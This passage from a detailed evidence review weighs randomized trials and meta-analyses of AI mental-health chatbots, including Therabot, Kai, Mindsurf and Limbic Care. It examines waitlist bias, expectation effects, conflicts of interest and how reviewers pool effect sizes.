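The paper gives a *d* of 0.43 for the psychodynamic chatbot against the waitlist, and 0.18 for the CBT chatbot. The first figure overstates the benefit because it compares final scores, and the psychodynamic group started about two points lower than the waitlist group. Based on changes in score, the two therapies look almost the same, with an advantage over the waitlist of 3.0 points (*d* of about 0.25) for the psychodynamic chatbot and 2.1 points (about 0.17) for the CBT one.

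These results don't show that the chatbots are ineffective. For the psychodynamic version, the interval for the difference in final scores runs from 12.7 points better than waiting to 2.2 points worse, which includes very large benefits. The researchers had planned for a moderate to large effect, and about a third of the people with chatbots did not complete the final questionnaires.

A month later the gap had widened. The psychodynamic group scored 7.9 points lower than the waitlist group, which was statistically significant, and the CBT group scored 6.2 points lower, which was not. Hlynsson and colleagues think the chatbots may have taught skills that help later, while the waitlist group's early improvement stalled. They could be right, but the evidence is weak. By then, only 43 of the 68 people with chatbots were still answering, compared with 31 of the 34 on the waitlist, and people who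 felt no better may have been more likely to stop. The paper's methods section also limits comparisons with the waitlist to the end of treatment, and the researchers had not published an analysis plan before collecting the data. The follow-up result is a good reason to run a bigger trial with a longer follow-up.

Hlynsson and colleagues suspect that the weekly questionnaires helped people on the waitlist improve so much. Someone who has to report every week on avoiding parties and phone calls may notice the habit and try to resist it. The prospect of a new AI treatment may also have helped. They call this speculative, and regression to the mean could also have contributed.

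### A well-being app at three American colleges

The fourth trial tested whether a chatbot can help people before they become ill. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, recruited 486 undergraduates at two universities and a community college in autumn 2024. Half got Flourish, an app in which a chatbot called Sunnie (built on OpenAI's GPT-4o models) checks in on the user's mood and suggests activities such as complimenting someone or walking in nature. These students had to try to use it at least two days a week for six weeks. The other half carried on as before, with whatever support their college offered.

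By the sixth week, students with the app reported more positive feelings than the others, with a *d* of 0.33. Loneliness fell slightly faster with the app, and belonging and resilience improved slightly more. Negative feelings, depression, anxiety and stress did not change. Cachia and colleagues point out that the students were not a clinical sample and used the app for only perhaps 5 to 20 minutes a week. As in the Rosie trial, people with few symptoms have little room to improve.

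The evidence is also weaker than the number of positive results suggests. Most of these results had *p* values between 0.02 and 0.05, so several would no longer be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of outcomes tested. Two of the researchers work for the company behind Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises the company and holds shares in it. Colleagues without such ties ran recruitment and data collection.

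### Do waitlists exaggerate the benefit?

In *Therabot Study Flawed and Biased*, a letter published by MindSite News, the chair of the Psychotherapy Action Network, which advocates for psychotherapy, objected that Therabot's developers had tested it themselves and compared it with doing nothing. The same criticism could be made of all four trials.

A waitlist could mislead in two ways. One is that waiting may hold people back, which could explain why effects in Cuijpers and colleagues' data were 0.32, or about a third, smaller against usual care (0.63) than against waitlists. If the same applied to chatbots, cutting Mindsurf's effect of 0.29 by a third would leave about 0.2, and subtracting the full 0.32 would leave no benefit.

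For Therabot, the full discount looks too large. If waiting had held people back, the waitlist group should have improved very little. Its improvement, divided by the starting standard deviation in the Ash pilot, which also recruited through Meta ads, was about 0.5 at four weeks and 0.85 at eight. The Swedish waitlist improved by 0.54 in four weeks. Both groups improved more than the waitlists that Cuijpers and colleagues pooled (0.37) and about as much as the usual-care groups (0.64), so there is little sign that waiting held them back. This check is rough, because regression to the mean may have been stronger in these trials than in the older ones. It can't be done for Mindsurf, because the researchers did not give the women the full depression questionnaire at the start.

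The other problem is that people given the chatbot know they have it, and their hopes can affect the scores they report. In *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?*, Kabrel (2025) argues that fluent chatbots may raise expectations especially high, and proposes a control chatbot that converses but provides no therapy. Neither a large improvement over the waitlist nor a larger sample would rule this problem out.

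Angelucci and colleagues did look for one version of it, in which participants report what they think the researchers want to hear. They told a random subset of the women the study's main hypothesis, and the app's apparent effect did not grow. The effect was also no larger among women who tended to give socially desirable answers. The researchers also point to two outcomes that are hard to fake: sleep calculated from reported bedtimes and waking times, and a reaction-time test with emotional words, on which women with the app were faster at one month but not at two or six. These checks make it unlikely that politeness explains the results. They don't exclude a placebo effect, because someone who believes an app will help may truly feel and sleep better, whatever the app contains.

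### What if the alternative is no care at all?

Defenders of these trials can answer that, for many people, the realistic alternative is no care at all. Mexico has one psychiatrist for every 100,000 people, compared with 16 in the United States, according to Angelucci and colleagues. American care is scarce too. The Center for Technology and Behavioral Health, the Dartmouth centre where Therabot was developed, estimates that the best-served parts of the country have about 35 providers for every 100,000 people, and that roughly a third of those people have a mental disorder in any given year. In a 2025 survey of American psychologists cited by Valley News, nearly half had no openings for new patients, and more than a third did not accept health insurance.

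This is a good argument about the purpose of the trials. A health ministry deciding whether to offer an app to people who would otherwise get no help needs to know how they would do with and without it. People who feel better have still benefited, even if part of the improvement comes from hope or from having something to do each evening. Even a small effect may justify the price. Angelucci and colleagues put the cost of Mindsurf at about a dollar per user per month when many people use it.

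Being on a trial's waitlist is different from having no care. People on the waitlist have volunteered for a treatment, learned that they must wait for it and started answering regular questions about their symptoms. This could make them do worse than people who were never promised treatment, though Hlynsson and colleagues suspect it makes them do better. Many participants could also get care elsewhere. Nearly a third of the Mexican women had seen a therapist in the year before the trial, and about 27% of the people in the Therabot trial were receiving other treatment.

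The argument also assumes that the choice is between this chatbot and nothing. Anyone who can install Therabot or Mindsurf can also use their phone to find free self-help books, exercise programs and general assistants. If one of those would have helped just as much, people could have had the benefit without the chatbot, and a waitlist trial wouldn't show this.

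## Do chatbots still help when the comparison group gets something too?

There is little evidence that chatbots help more than other treatments or tools. In an Israeli trial, students who used a chatbot called Kai ended up less anxious than students in group therapy, but the group therapy reduced anxiety no more than a waitlist did. In an American trial, people used a generative CBT app for almost four times as long as others used a workbook covering the same material, but symptoms fell about equally in both groups. A third trial compared two AI tools, and the newer one reduced students' stress slightly more over a single session.

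### Kai, group therapy and a waitlist

Kai is a generative chatbot that works in WhatsApp and iMessage. It combines open conversation with exercises from CBT and several related therapies, sends prompts every morning and evening, and keeps a record of earlier conversations. Software scans messages for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians review the messages it flags.

*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 977 university students in Israel. All had symptoms of anxiety or depression on a short screening questionnaire, and none was in psychotherapy or taking psychiatric medication. The trial randomly assigned 329 students to use the chatbot Kai for 12 weeks, 324 to weekly 90-minute group therapy, and 324 to a waitlist. Each therapy group had about 20 students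 and a licensed clinical psychologist, and the sessions taught many of the same techniques as Kai.

| Group | Anxiety (GAD-7), start | 12 weeks | Change | Depression (PHQ-9), start | 12 weeks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | 7.22 | 6.31 | −0.91 | 7.64 | 6.72 | −0.92 |
| Group therapy | 7.47 | 8.65 | +1.18 | 8.15 | 7.88 | −0.27 |
| Waitlist | 7.50 | 8.66 | +1.16 | 7.91 | 8.90 | +0.99 |

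On anxiety, the Kai group ended up about 2.1 points better off than either of the other groups, a *d* of roughly 0.43. Its average score fell by only 0.9 points, and the other 1.2 points, or 56% of the gap, came from the students without Kai getting worse. About half of Kai's 1.9-point advantage over the waitlist in depression also came from the waitlist group getting worse.

Stopping people from getting worse is a real benefit. According to Reichman University's press release *Therapy at your fingertips*, the trial took place during prolonged security tensions, which all three groups lived through. Kai may have protected students from some of the strain. In a calmer period, students without Kai would worsen less, so the gap might be smaller.

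But the tensions don't easily explain the whole pattern. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell slightly in all three groups, while anxiety rose in two of them. Of the 110 waitlist students who started with a GAD-7 score of at least 10, only eight were below 10 after 12 weeks, compared with 52 of 92 in the Kai group who started in the same range. Regression to the mean alone would normally bring more than eight below the threshold. Disappointment may have contributed. Students had to be willing to accept either the app or a group, but some probably hoped for the app, and everyone knew what they had been given.

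### Was the group therapy a fair benchmark?

Students in group therapy attended 10.3 of the 12 sessions on average, and 91% said the sessions were helpful, but their anxiety rose as much as it did on the waitlist. Kai's advantage over group therapy (2.10 points) is therefore almost identical to its advantage over the waitlist (2.08 points), so for anxiety the comparison with therapy adds little to the comparison with the waitlist.

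Depression is a better test because the group therapy did work for it, beating the waitlist by 1.25 points. Kai beat the group therapy by another 0.65 points (95% interval 0.01 to 1.30), but this difference did not meet the stricter significance threshold that the researchers used because they were testing several outcomes. Three months later, Kai's estimated advantage was 0.86 points, but the interval included zero. For depression, Kai may be slightly better than this kind of group therapy, or about as good.

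This kind of group therapy also gave each student fairly little time to talk. If 20 students share 90 minutes equally and the psychologist says nothing, each has four and a half minutes. Shoshani and colleagues estimate that students spent 82 minutes a week with Kai. (They seem to have assumed a typing speed of 20 words a minute, since all their estimates equal the number of words written divided by 20.) That is almost as long as a group session, but students could spend all of it on their own problems, whenever they needed help. The researchers accept that these differences in availability and personal attention may explain part of Kai's advantage.

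In HCPLive's interview *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani suggested that a weekly group may not have been enough for some students under prolonged stress, and cautioned against taking the finding to mean that AI is better than therapy.

An earlier trial compared the rule-based chatbot Woebot with a clinician-led CBT group. *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*, a review, reports that Woebot was non-inferior to the group for depression after four weeks. But the review gives no effect size and notes that the trial reported no significance testing, and similar averages alone are weak evidence of non-inferiority.

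### One trial in two papers

The figures above come from a July 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*. Three months earlier, *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, by Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, reported nearly the same results in *JAMA Network Open*, with 995 students instead of 977. In that paper, Kai's advantage in anxiety was 2.17 points over group therapy and 2.15 over the waitlist.

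These are almost certainly two reports of one trial, so counting them separately would count nearly every student twice. They have the same eight authors, the same three groups and the same period. The *npj* paper gives the registration number ISRCTN61075527, and that registry entry, *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (ISRCTN, 2025), links to the *JAMA Network Open* paper as the trial's results. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) also treat them as one study in their review of trials with students, *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*.

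The *npj* paper calls the trial pre-registered, but the registration dates from 12 May 2025, and both papers say the trial began in early April. Registering a trial before it starts lets readers check whether the researchers changed their plans after seeing the data. The delay is less serious because nobody could have finished the 12 weeks before the trial was registered. A more specific concern is that the *JAMA Network Open* abstract names only five of the six primary outcomes in the registry entry. It omits substance use, which the researchers predicted Kai would reduce.

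The registry entry also describes a second experiment, comparing Kai with weekly individual counselling at the university over three months. Individual counselling would be a much harder test for Kai than therapy in groups of 20. The registry marks the study as completed but lists no results for the second experiment. The final enrolment is 995, the same as in the group therapy trial, so the second experiment may not have taken place.

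Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is a professor at Reichman University and chief psychologist at Kai.ai, the company that makes the chatbot. According to the registry entry, the study had no external funding. A research assistant with no ties to the company handled the random assignment, and the data analysts didn't know which group was which. These precautions protect against some kinds of bias, but they can't make up for a weak comparison treatment.

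Kai may also have affected whether students wanted other help. Dolan (2026), in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*, reports that students with Kai became less likely to say they intended to seek traditional therapy. But in the Mexican trial of Mindsurf, women with the app saw therapists more often. The two findings are compatible, since people don't always do what they intend, and a student who feels better may need therapy less. Together, they don't establish whether chatbots make people more or less likely to seek human care.

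### The same exercises, as an app or a workbook

Kai differed from the therapy groups in too many ways for the trial to show which differences mattered. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) made a cleaner comparison by giving two groups the same CBT material in different forms.

Researchers recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. None was in therapy. Each person chose a course on low mood, worry or sleep. The 322 people in the app group worked through it with Limbic Care, a generative chatbot that could fit the exercises to their problems and that they could also chat with freely. The other 218 got the same course as a digital workbook, with text, pictures and blank boxes to fill in. The researchers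 paid people to answer weekly surveys but not to use the materials.

| Average over six weeks | Limbic Care | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9 points) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7 points) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

People clearly used the app more than the workbook. By the sixth week, the average person in the app group spent five minutes with the app, while the average person in the workbook group spent 30 seconds with the workbook. The real gap is probably a little smaller than these figures suggest, because 10% of the workbook group printed the workbook and the researchers couldn't track reading on paper.

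Symptoms improved no more with the app than with the workbook. Anxiety fell slightly further in the workbook group, but that group had started about a point higher, so it had more room to improve. Unlike the small trials of Wysa and Woebot, this one can rule out most worthwhile benefits. When the estimated weekly difference in improvement is multiplied over six weeks, the 95% intervals exclude a one-point difference in either direction for both depression and anxiety. About 83% of each group answered the final survey, so uneven attrition is unlikely to have hidden a benefit.

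Without a waitlist, it is hard to tell whether both versions helped or neither did. McFadyen and colleagues think both probably did, partly because symptoms fell further than they typically do on waitlists. But much of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Depression scores on the Therabot waitlist fell by 2.63 points in only four weeks, although those people were more depressed to begin with. And it is hard to believe that 16 minutes with a workbook, spread over six weeks, lowered anxiety by three points.

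### Does using a chatbot more make it work better?

In both trials, people who used their materials more also improved more. Shoshani and colleagues suggest this helps explain why lonely students benefited most from Kai. The loneliest students wrote about twice as many words a week as the least lonely. But, as in the Woebot trial with new mothers, people who are already recovering may find it easier to keep using an app.

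The Limbic Care trial is a better test, because it randomly assigned one group a product that people used almost four times as much. If more use reliably led to more improvement, that group should have improved more. It didn't, but an hour of use over six weeks may be too little to make a difference. People in the Therabot trial spent about six hours with their chatbot over eight weeks.

What people do in the app may also matter. Limbic Care offers guided sessions, in which the chatbot asks about a problem and picks an exercise that fits it. The 94 people who tried these sessions improved more in daily functioning than the 90 people who made reasonable use of the workbook. McFadyen and colleagues treat this only as an idea for future trials, because people chose the guided sessions themselves.

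The researchers' affiliations include Limbic Limited, the London company that makes the app, and the company's therapists wrote the workbook. They modelled it on materials used by NHS Talking Therapies, but no earlier trial had shown that it worked. A company could make its app look better by comparing it with a dull workbook. The symptom results didn't favour the app here, but a dull workbook could have widened the gap in engagement.

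The researchers had planned to test whether the app was non-inferior to the workbook, but instead tested whether it was better. This makes little difference to the conclusion, because the intervals are narrow enough to show that neither version was much better than the other.

### Two AI tools in a single session

*Generative Experiences for Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Bhattacharjee, Liut and colleagues, 2026) compared two tools that ran on the same language model, GPT-4.1. The new tool, GUIDE, creates a short exercise for each person. It asks five questions about a stressful situation and writes a summary that the person can correct. The model then drafts three CBT exercises, scores them against eight criteria such as safety and practicality, and selects the best. It does the same for the format, which can include text, recorded speech, pictures and timers. An exercise might have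 the person practise a difficult conversation aloud or plan a small next step.

The comparison tool was adapted from one that the nonprofit Mental Health America has offered to the public. It always uses cognitive restructuring. The user describes a situation, chooses up to three thinking errors from a list of 13 and writes a more balanced thought, with suggestions from the model.

The analysis covered 237 computer science students, who rated how stressful their situation was from 1 to 5 before and after the session. Ratings fell by 0.65 with GUIDE and 0.35 with the comparison tool, a difference with an effect size (*d*) of 0.39. The researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect an advantage only in the expected direction, but the difference is large enough that a two-sided test would very likely have detected it too.

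The benefit is still modest, at less than a third of one step on the scale. The students gave the second rating right after the session, so the trial can't show whether they felt better the next day, and it didn't measure whether depression or anxiety improved. It also can't show which part of GUIDE helped, because the tools differed in the range of exercises, the use of sound and pictures, and the order of the steps. Although GUIDE tailors both the exercise and its format, students did not find it more personal, giving it an average rating of 3.39, compared with 3.40 for the older tool.

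### What does each comparison isolate?

A chatbot could help people by giving them attention through regular check-ins. Its content, such as a CBT exercise, may teach them something useful, and conversation can fit that content to their situation or make them feel less alone. People can also feel better because they expect to. In a waitlist trial, any of these effects would add to the chatbot's measured benefit, but in a comparison of two treatments, effects common to both largely cancel out.

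Comparing two chatbots controls for more of the factors other than the type of therapy. In the Swedish trial of chatbots for social anxiety, only the type of therapy differed, and the two chatbots did about equally well. Hlynsson and colleagues also found that both groups formed a bond with their chatbot early on. These results fit the idea that conversation, attention or expectation matters more than the particular therapy, but the groups were too small to rule out a worthwhile difference between the chatbots.

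Two British trials with students compared MYLO, a rule-based chatbot that helps people work through a problem, with ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s. When Shao and colleagues combined the results, depression was slightly lower with ELIZA, by 0.17 standard deviations. But the uncertainty interval runs from a moderate advantage for MYLO to a large one for ELIZA, so the trials don't show whether MYLO's problem-solving method adds anything to a typed conversation.

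| Comparison | Roughly the same for both groups | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Kai and group therapy | Many of the techniques, length of treatment | Conversation, availability, privacy, contact with other people, expectation |
| Limbic Care and a workbook | CBT content, weekly surveys | Conversation, tailoring, expectation |
| GUIDE and cognitive restructuring | Language model, attention, probably expectation | Choice of exercise, format |
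| CBT and psychodynamic chatbots | Conversation, attention, probably expectation | Type of therapy |
| MYLO and ELIZA | Typed conversation with a program | Problem-solving method |

Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) compared a therapy chatbot with a general assistant, ChatGPT, in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*.

### The problem of knowing which treatment you got

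Participants in the trials of Kai and Limbic Care were not blinded, meaning they could tell which treatment they were getting, because a chatbot is easy to distinguish from a workbook. Their hopes could therefore affect their answers. Drug trials can avoid this problem by using identical pills.

People given a new AI app may expect more improvement than people given a workbook, which would make the app look better. Limbic Care still showed no advantage in symptoms, so high expectations can't easily explain its result. But some of Kai's reported advantage could reflect students' enthusiasm for the app or disappointment in the other groups, and the trial can't separate these from the effect of the conversations.

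Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms*, assigned 90 young adults in China to a CBT chatbot, a human counsellor or no treatment. To equalize expectations, they told everyone in the first two groups that they were talking to an AI. The counsellors were psychology and psychiatry students with three months of training, who practised writing like a chatbot. Both groups had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks, so the chatbot had no advantage in availability. In interviews afterwards, nobody in the human group said unprompted that they had suspected their counsellor was a person.

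Anxiety fell by 1.94 points with the chatbot and 3.57 points with humans presented as an AI. In the intention-to-treat analysis, neither result was significantly better than no treatment, though with 30 people in each group the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Participants rated the human sessions as more helpful, by 63.7 to 54.0 on a scale from 15 to 75. Since both groups thought they had an AI, that gap more likely came from what the counsellors wrote than from different beliefs about them. Participants described the human replies as more emotionally supportive.

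The chatbot ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is far behind current models, so a newer chatbot might close the gap. The method is still useful. A Swedish trial with six groups, reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, also deceived some participants about who wrote their feedback.

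## What do the trials show when they are pooled?

Pooled results suggest that chatbots lower depression by about 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations by the end of treatment, or roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points on the PHQ-9. Estimates for anxiety vary more, from almost nothing to more than 0.4 standard deviations. The reviewers who formally assessed the certainty of these averages rated it low. Few trials measured whether any benefit lasted three months.

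### How reviewers combine trials

A meta-analysis is a weighted average of trial results, in which more precise trials count for more. The simplest method assumes that every trial measures the same true effect, so results differ only by chance. That is implausible for chatbots, since a two-week trial of Woebot with students and a six-month trial of Mindsurf in Mexico tested different programs on different people. Most reviewers therefore use a random-effects model, which assumes that the true effect itself varies from trial to trial. It weights each trial as follows:

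$$w_i = \frac{1}{SE_i^2 + \tau^2}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{\sum w_i d_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Here *d* is a trial's effect, *SE* is its standard error and τ (tau) is the estimated standard deviation of the true effects. If τ is zero, a trial with half the standard error of another gets four times the weight. As τ grows, the weights become more equal, so small trials have more influence on the average. This is a drawback if small trials tend to overestimate the effect.

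Heterogeneity is the variation in true effects across trials. Reviewers often report it as *I*², the percentage of the variation in results that chance doesn't explain. The prediction interval is easier to interpret because it gives the range where the true effect in a new, similar trial would probably lie, whereas a confidence interval covers only the uncertainty about the average effect.

The two can look very different. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, pooled ten trials with 1,301 people. The average effect on depression was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.17 to 0.62, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.115. They estimated τ² at 0.077, so true effects typically differ from the average by about 0.28. With ten trials, the multiplier for a 95% prediction interval is 2.31:

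$$0.40 \pm 2.31\sqrt{0.077 + 0.115^2} \approx 0.40 \pm 0.69$$

The interval runs from −0.29 to 1.09. The average chatbot in these trials very probably helped, but the next one could help a great deal or do slight harm. The same figures imply roughly a one in ten chance that its true effect would be zero or worse.

### The main results side by side

Two reviews from 2023 found quite different average effects on depression. He, Yang and colleagues, in *Conversational Agent Interventions for Mental Health Problems*, searched for trials up to May 2022 and found an effect of 0.29. Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of AI-based conversational agents for promoting mental health*, searched for trials up to a year later and found 0.64, with larger effects for generative chatbots. The interval around Li and colleagues' estimate included 0.29.

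Sohn, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta analysis of chatbots*, have since pooled 39 trials of all kinds of chatbots. Others have asked narrower questions. Gong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy, User Engagement, and Acceptability of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Oriented Psychological Chatbots*, included only chatbots that use CBT, as Yuan and colleagues did. Hang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of CBT-based NLP-enabled AI conversational agents for mental health intervention*, included only CBT chatbots that interpret what users type or say. Du, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Efficacy of Rule-Based Versus Large Language Model-Based Chatbots*, analyzed rule-based chatbots and those based on large language models separately. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, included only chatbots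 that were at least partly generative. Shao and colleagues included only trials with university students.

In the table, positive numbers favour the chatbot and brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Review | Search ended | Trials | Chatbots | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | May 2023 | 15 | AI-based | 0.64 (0.17 to 1.12) | Not significant |
| Du and colleagues | July 2025 | 9 | Rule-based | 0.27 (0.02 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.07 to 0.37) |
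| Du and colleagues | July 2025 | 6 | Language-model | 0.41 (−0.73 to 1.55) | 0.71 (−0.33 to 1.76) |
| Zhang and colleagues | March 2025 | 14 | Generative or partly generative | 0.49 (0.03 to 0.96) | 0.43 (−0.18 to 1.03) |
| Sohn and colleagues | October 2025 | 39 | Any | 0.31 (0.17 to 0.46) | 0.28 (0.05 to 0.51) |
| Gong and colleagues | February 2026 | 29 | CBT | 0.55 (0.40 to 0.70) | 0.26 (0.14 to 0.37) |
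| Hang and colleagues | February 2025 | 15 | CBT, with language processing | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.51) | 0.18 (0.05 to 0.31) |
| Shao and colleagues | August 2026 | 3 for depression, 4 for anxiety | Any, for students | 0.41 (0.27 to 0.56) | 0.44 (0.27 to 0.60) |
| Yuan and colleagues | August 2026 | 10 | CBT, mostly rule-based | 0.40 (0.17 to 0.62) | 0.03 (−0.09 to 0.15) |

Two of the 15 studies in Du and colleagues' review were not randomized. Shao and colleagues' figures cover only comparisons with a waitlist or a similarly minimal control.

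The reviews' agreement on depression is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many trials. The trial of Emohaa, a Chinese chatbot, is in at least four of them. The effects are also much smaller than those Cuijpers and colleagues found for human therapy. Even so, *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, which summarizes earlier reviews, lists an 18-trial review that described an effect of 0.26 on depression as similar to that of face-to-face therapy.

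### Why the depression estimates differ

Gong and colleagues' 0.55 is the highest of the 2026 estimates in the table, probably because of how they calculated it. They divided the difference in improvement by the standard deviation of people's changes in score, where most reviewers use the standard deviation of the scores themselves. When a trial gave no way to work out the first of these, they estimated it by assuming a correlation, *r*, between scores before and after treatment. If scores are equally spread at both times, the formula is

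$$SD_{\text{change}} = SD\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

For depression they assumed an *r* of 0.85, which makes the standard deviation of the changes 0.55 times that of the scores. Dividing by this smaller number makes the same benefit in points look 1.8 times as large. For anxiety they assumed an *r* of 0.67, which makes the benefit look 1.2 times as large. If these assumptions applied to every trial, the averages in the usual units would be about 0.30 for depression and 0.21 for anxiety, close to Sohn and colleagues' results.

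The assumption for depression also looks unrealistic. With the standard deviations from the Ash pilot, an *r* of 0.85 implies that changes in PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of about 3 points. In the Therabot trial, that standard deviation was about 6 points.

Gong and colleagues also removed five trials whose results were far from the rest. The average rose to 0.65 and the prediction interval no longer included zero, which they took as a sign of robustness. But removing the most unusual results will nearly always narrow the interval, whether or not those trials were flawed. A developer can't know in advance that a trial of a new chatbot won't also have an unusual result.

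A data error may have affected another review, *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions*, which pooled 11 trials and found an average effect of 0.46. Leaving out the first Woebot trial reduced *I*² from 87% to 60%. But Im and Woo put that trial's effect at 0.44, almost exactly the average, and removing an average result can't make the others agree much better. The reviewers must have used a very different figure for Woebot. They may have mistaken standard errors for standard deviations, which would multiply the effect of a trial this size by five or six. Shao and colleagues left the trial out of their averages because its results were not reported in a form they could pool.

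The pooled result also depends on what counts as a mental health chatbot. Zhang and colleagues included trials in which people practised English with a chatbot or used ChatGPT to learn about anaesthesia before surgery, because these trials measured anxiety. In one of their analyses, chatbots meant mainly for company or emotional support had an effect of 0.77, while those meant for specific tasks had almost none. The overall average of 0.30 for all symptoms describes neither group well. The paper reports a total of 6,314 participants, but the sample sizes listed for the 14 trials add up to 2,375, so the larger figure probably counts many people once for each outcome or comparison.

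### Who took part, and what the others got

The clearest pattern in Sohn and colleagues' data is that the effect on depression was larger in groups with more severe symptoms. The average effect was 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 among people with milder symptoms and 0.07 among people recruited without regard to symptoms. This fits the results for Rosie and Flourish, whose users mostly had little depression to relieve.

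However, the figure of 0.64 is not an estimate for patients with depression, because only two of the ten clinical trials recruited people for depression: Therabot's and a trial of Woebot with 17 adolescents. Most of the others enrolled people with conditions such as insomnia, diabetes, Parkinson's disease or chronic pain. Sohn and colleagues caution that regression to the mean could contribute to the pattern. It seems unlikely to explain much, since it should affect the chatbot and control groups alike.

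The results by type of comparison are harder to make sense of. In Yuan and colleagues' review, chatbots had an effect of 0.53 compared with books but only 0.19 compared with waitlists. Taken literally, this would mean that giving people a book is worse than putting them on a waitlist. Gong and colleagues also found a slightly larger effect on depression against active comparators (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49).

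A better explanation is that the trials enrolled different people. Four of Yuan and colleagues' five book trials recruited students or young adults with symptoms. The largest of their three waitlist trials tested the chatbot Vitalk on health workers in Malawi and found an effect of 0.07. Randomization within each trial doesn't make its participants comparable to those in another trial. Gong and colleagues also counted usual care as an active comparator, although it may involve very little.

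The same problem affects other subgroup results, and the reviews contradict one another on age. Yuan et al. and Hang et al. found larger effects in younger adults, but Li et al. found larger effects in older people, and Gong et al. found no relationship.

### Why is anxiety so inconsistent?

The two reviews with the latest searches report very different average effects on anxiety, 0.44 in Shao and colleagues' review and 0.03 in Yuan and colleagues'. Much of the gap comes from which trials they include. Shao and colleagues' average depends heavily on the Kai trial, which is several times larger than the others and found that anxiety rose in the waitlist group and fell slightly in the chatbot group. Yuan and colleagues' review does not include the Kai trial, and eight of the review's ten trials tested rule-based chatbots.

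Yuan et al. and Hang et al. both suggest that chatbots help less with anxiety because they leave out exposure, in which people gradually face what they fear. Each team found only one trial in its review whose chatbot used exposure. The explanation is plausible, since exposure is an important part of CBT for many anxiety disorders. A trial could test it by comparing the same chatbot with and without exposure exercises. The samples may also matter, because a trial that recruits people for depression will include some who have little anxiety to begin with.

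### Are language-model chatbots worse than scripted ones?

Du and colleagues estimated a larger effect on depression for language-model chatbots (0.41) than for rule-based chatbots (0.27), but only the effect for rule-based chatbots was statistically significant. The estimate for language-model chatbots was not significant because it came from only three studies, so the result doesn't show that these chatbots are ineffective.

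With so few studies, it is hard to estimate how much their results vary, so the confidence interval has to extend more than four standard errors in each direction instead of about two. It runs from −0.73 to 1.55, which includes both serious harm and a benefit larger than that of most therapies. In the direct comparison, which is more informative, rule-based chatbots did worse by 0.10. The interval runs from 0.75 worse to 0.57 better, so either design could be considerably better than the other.

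The remaining reviews don't settle whether generative chatbots work better than rule-based ones. Yuan and colleagues found effect sizes of 0.25 for rule-based and 0.27 for generative chatbots, but only two trials were in the generative group. Sohn and colleagues had eight trials of generative chatbots and found no significant difference, but they warn that their result for these chatbots may reflect too few trials. Gong and colleagues compared rule-based with "AI-based" chatbots, a category that can include scripted apps that use machine learning to interpret messages.

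Reviewers also disagree about which chatbots are generative. The table shows how they classified three Chinese chatbots. In the table, "rule-based" means what the reviews call "retrieval-based."

| Chatbot | Sohn and colleagues | Hang and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XiaoE | Rule-based | Both | Generative | Generative |
| XiaoNan | Generative | Rule-based | Rule-based | Not included |
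| Emohaa | Both | Generative | Generative | Both |

When a group has only two or three trials, reclassifying one chatbot can change the pooled result. The generative chatbots in these reviews are also old. XiaoE's trial came out in 2022 and Emohaa's in 2023, so even a precise average of such trials would be weak evidence about a chatbot built on a current model.

### Recent trials the reviews missed

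None of the reviews includes Mindsurf, which had more participants (1,964) than Yuan and colleagues' ten trials combined. All the searches ended before the Rosie results appeared in November 2026. The Kai results came out in April 2026, too late for every review except those by Shao and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues. Yuan and colleagues repeated their search that August but added no trials, so their averages omit both Kai and Therabot. Zhang and colleagues included Therabot and an early report of the Limbic Care trial.

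Adding the missing trials would probably not move the average for depression far from 0.3. Mindsurf improved overall mental health by 0.29 standard deviations, and Kai reduced depression compared with a waitlist. Flourish and Rosie did not detectably reduce it, and Limbic Care did no better than a workbook. The bigger change would be that reviewers would finally have enough trials of generative chatbots to analyze those with waitlists separately from those with stronger comparators.

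### Do small trials exaggerate the benefit?

Researchers may leave a small, disappointing trial unpublished, but they usually publish a large one whatever its result. If so, the small trials in the literature will report larger benefits, on average, than the large ones. To detect this pattern, Egger's test checks whether less precise trials report bigger effects.

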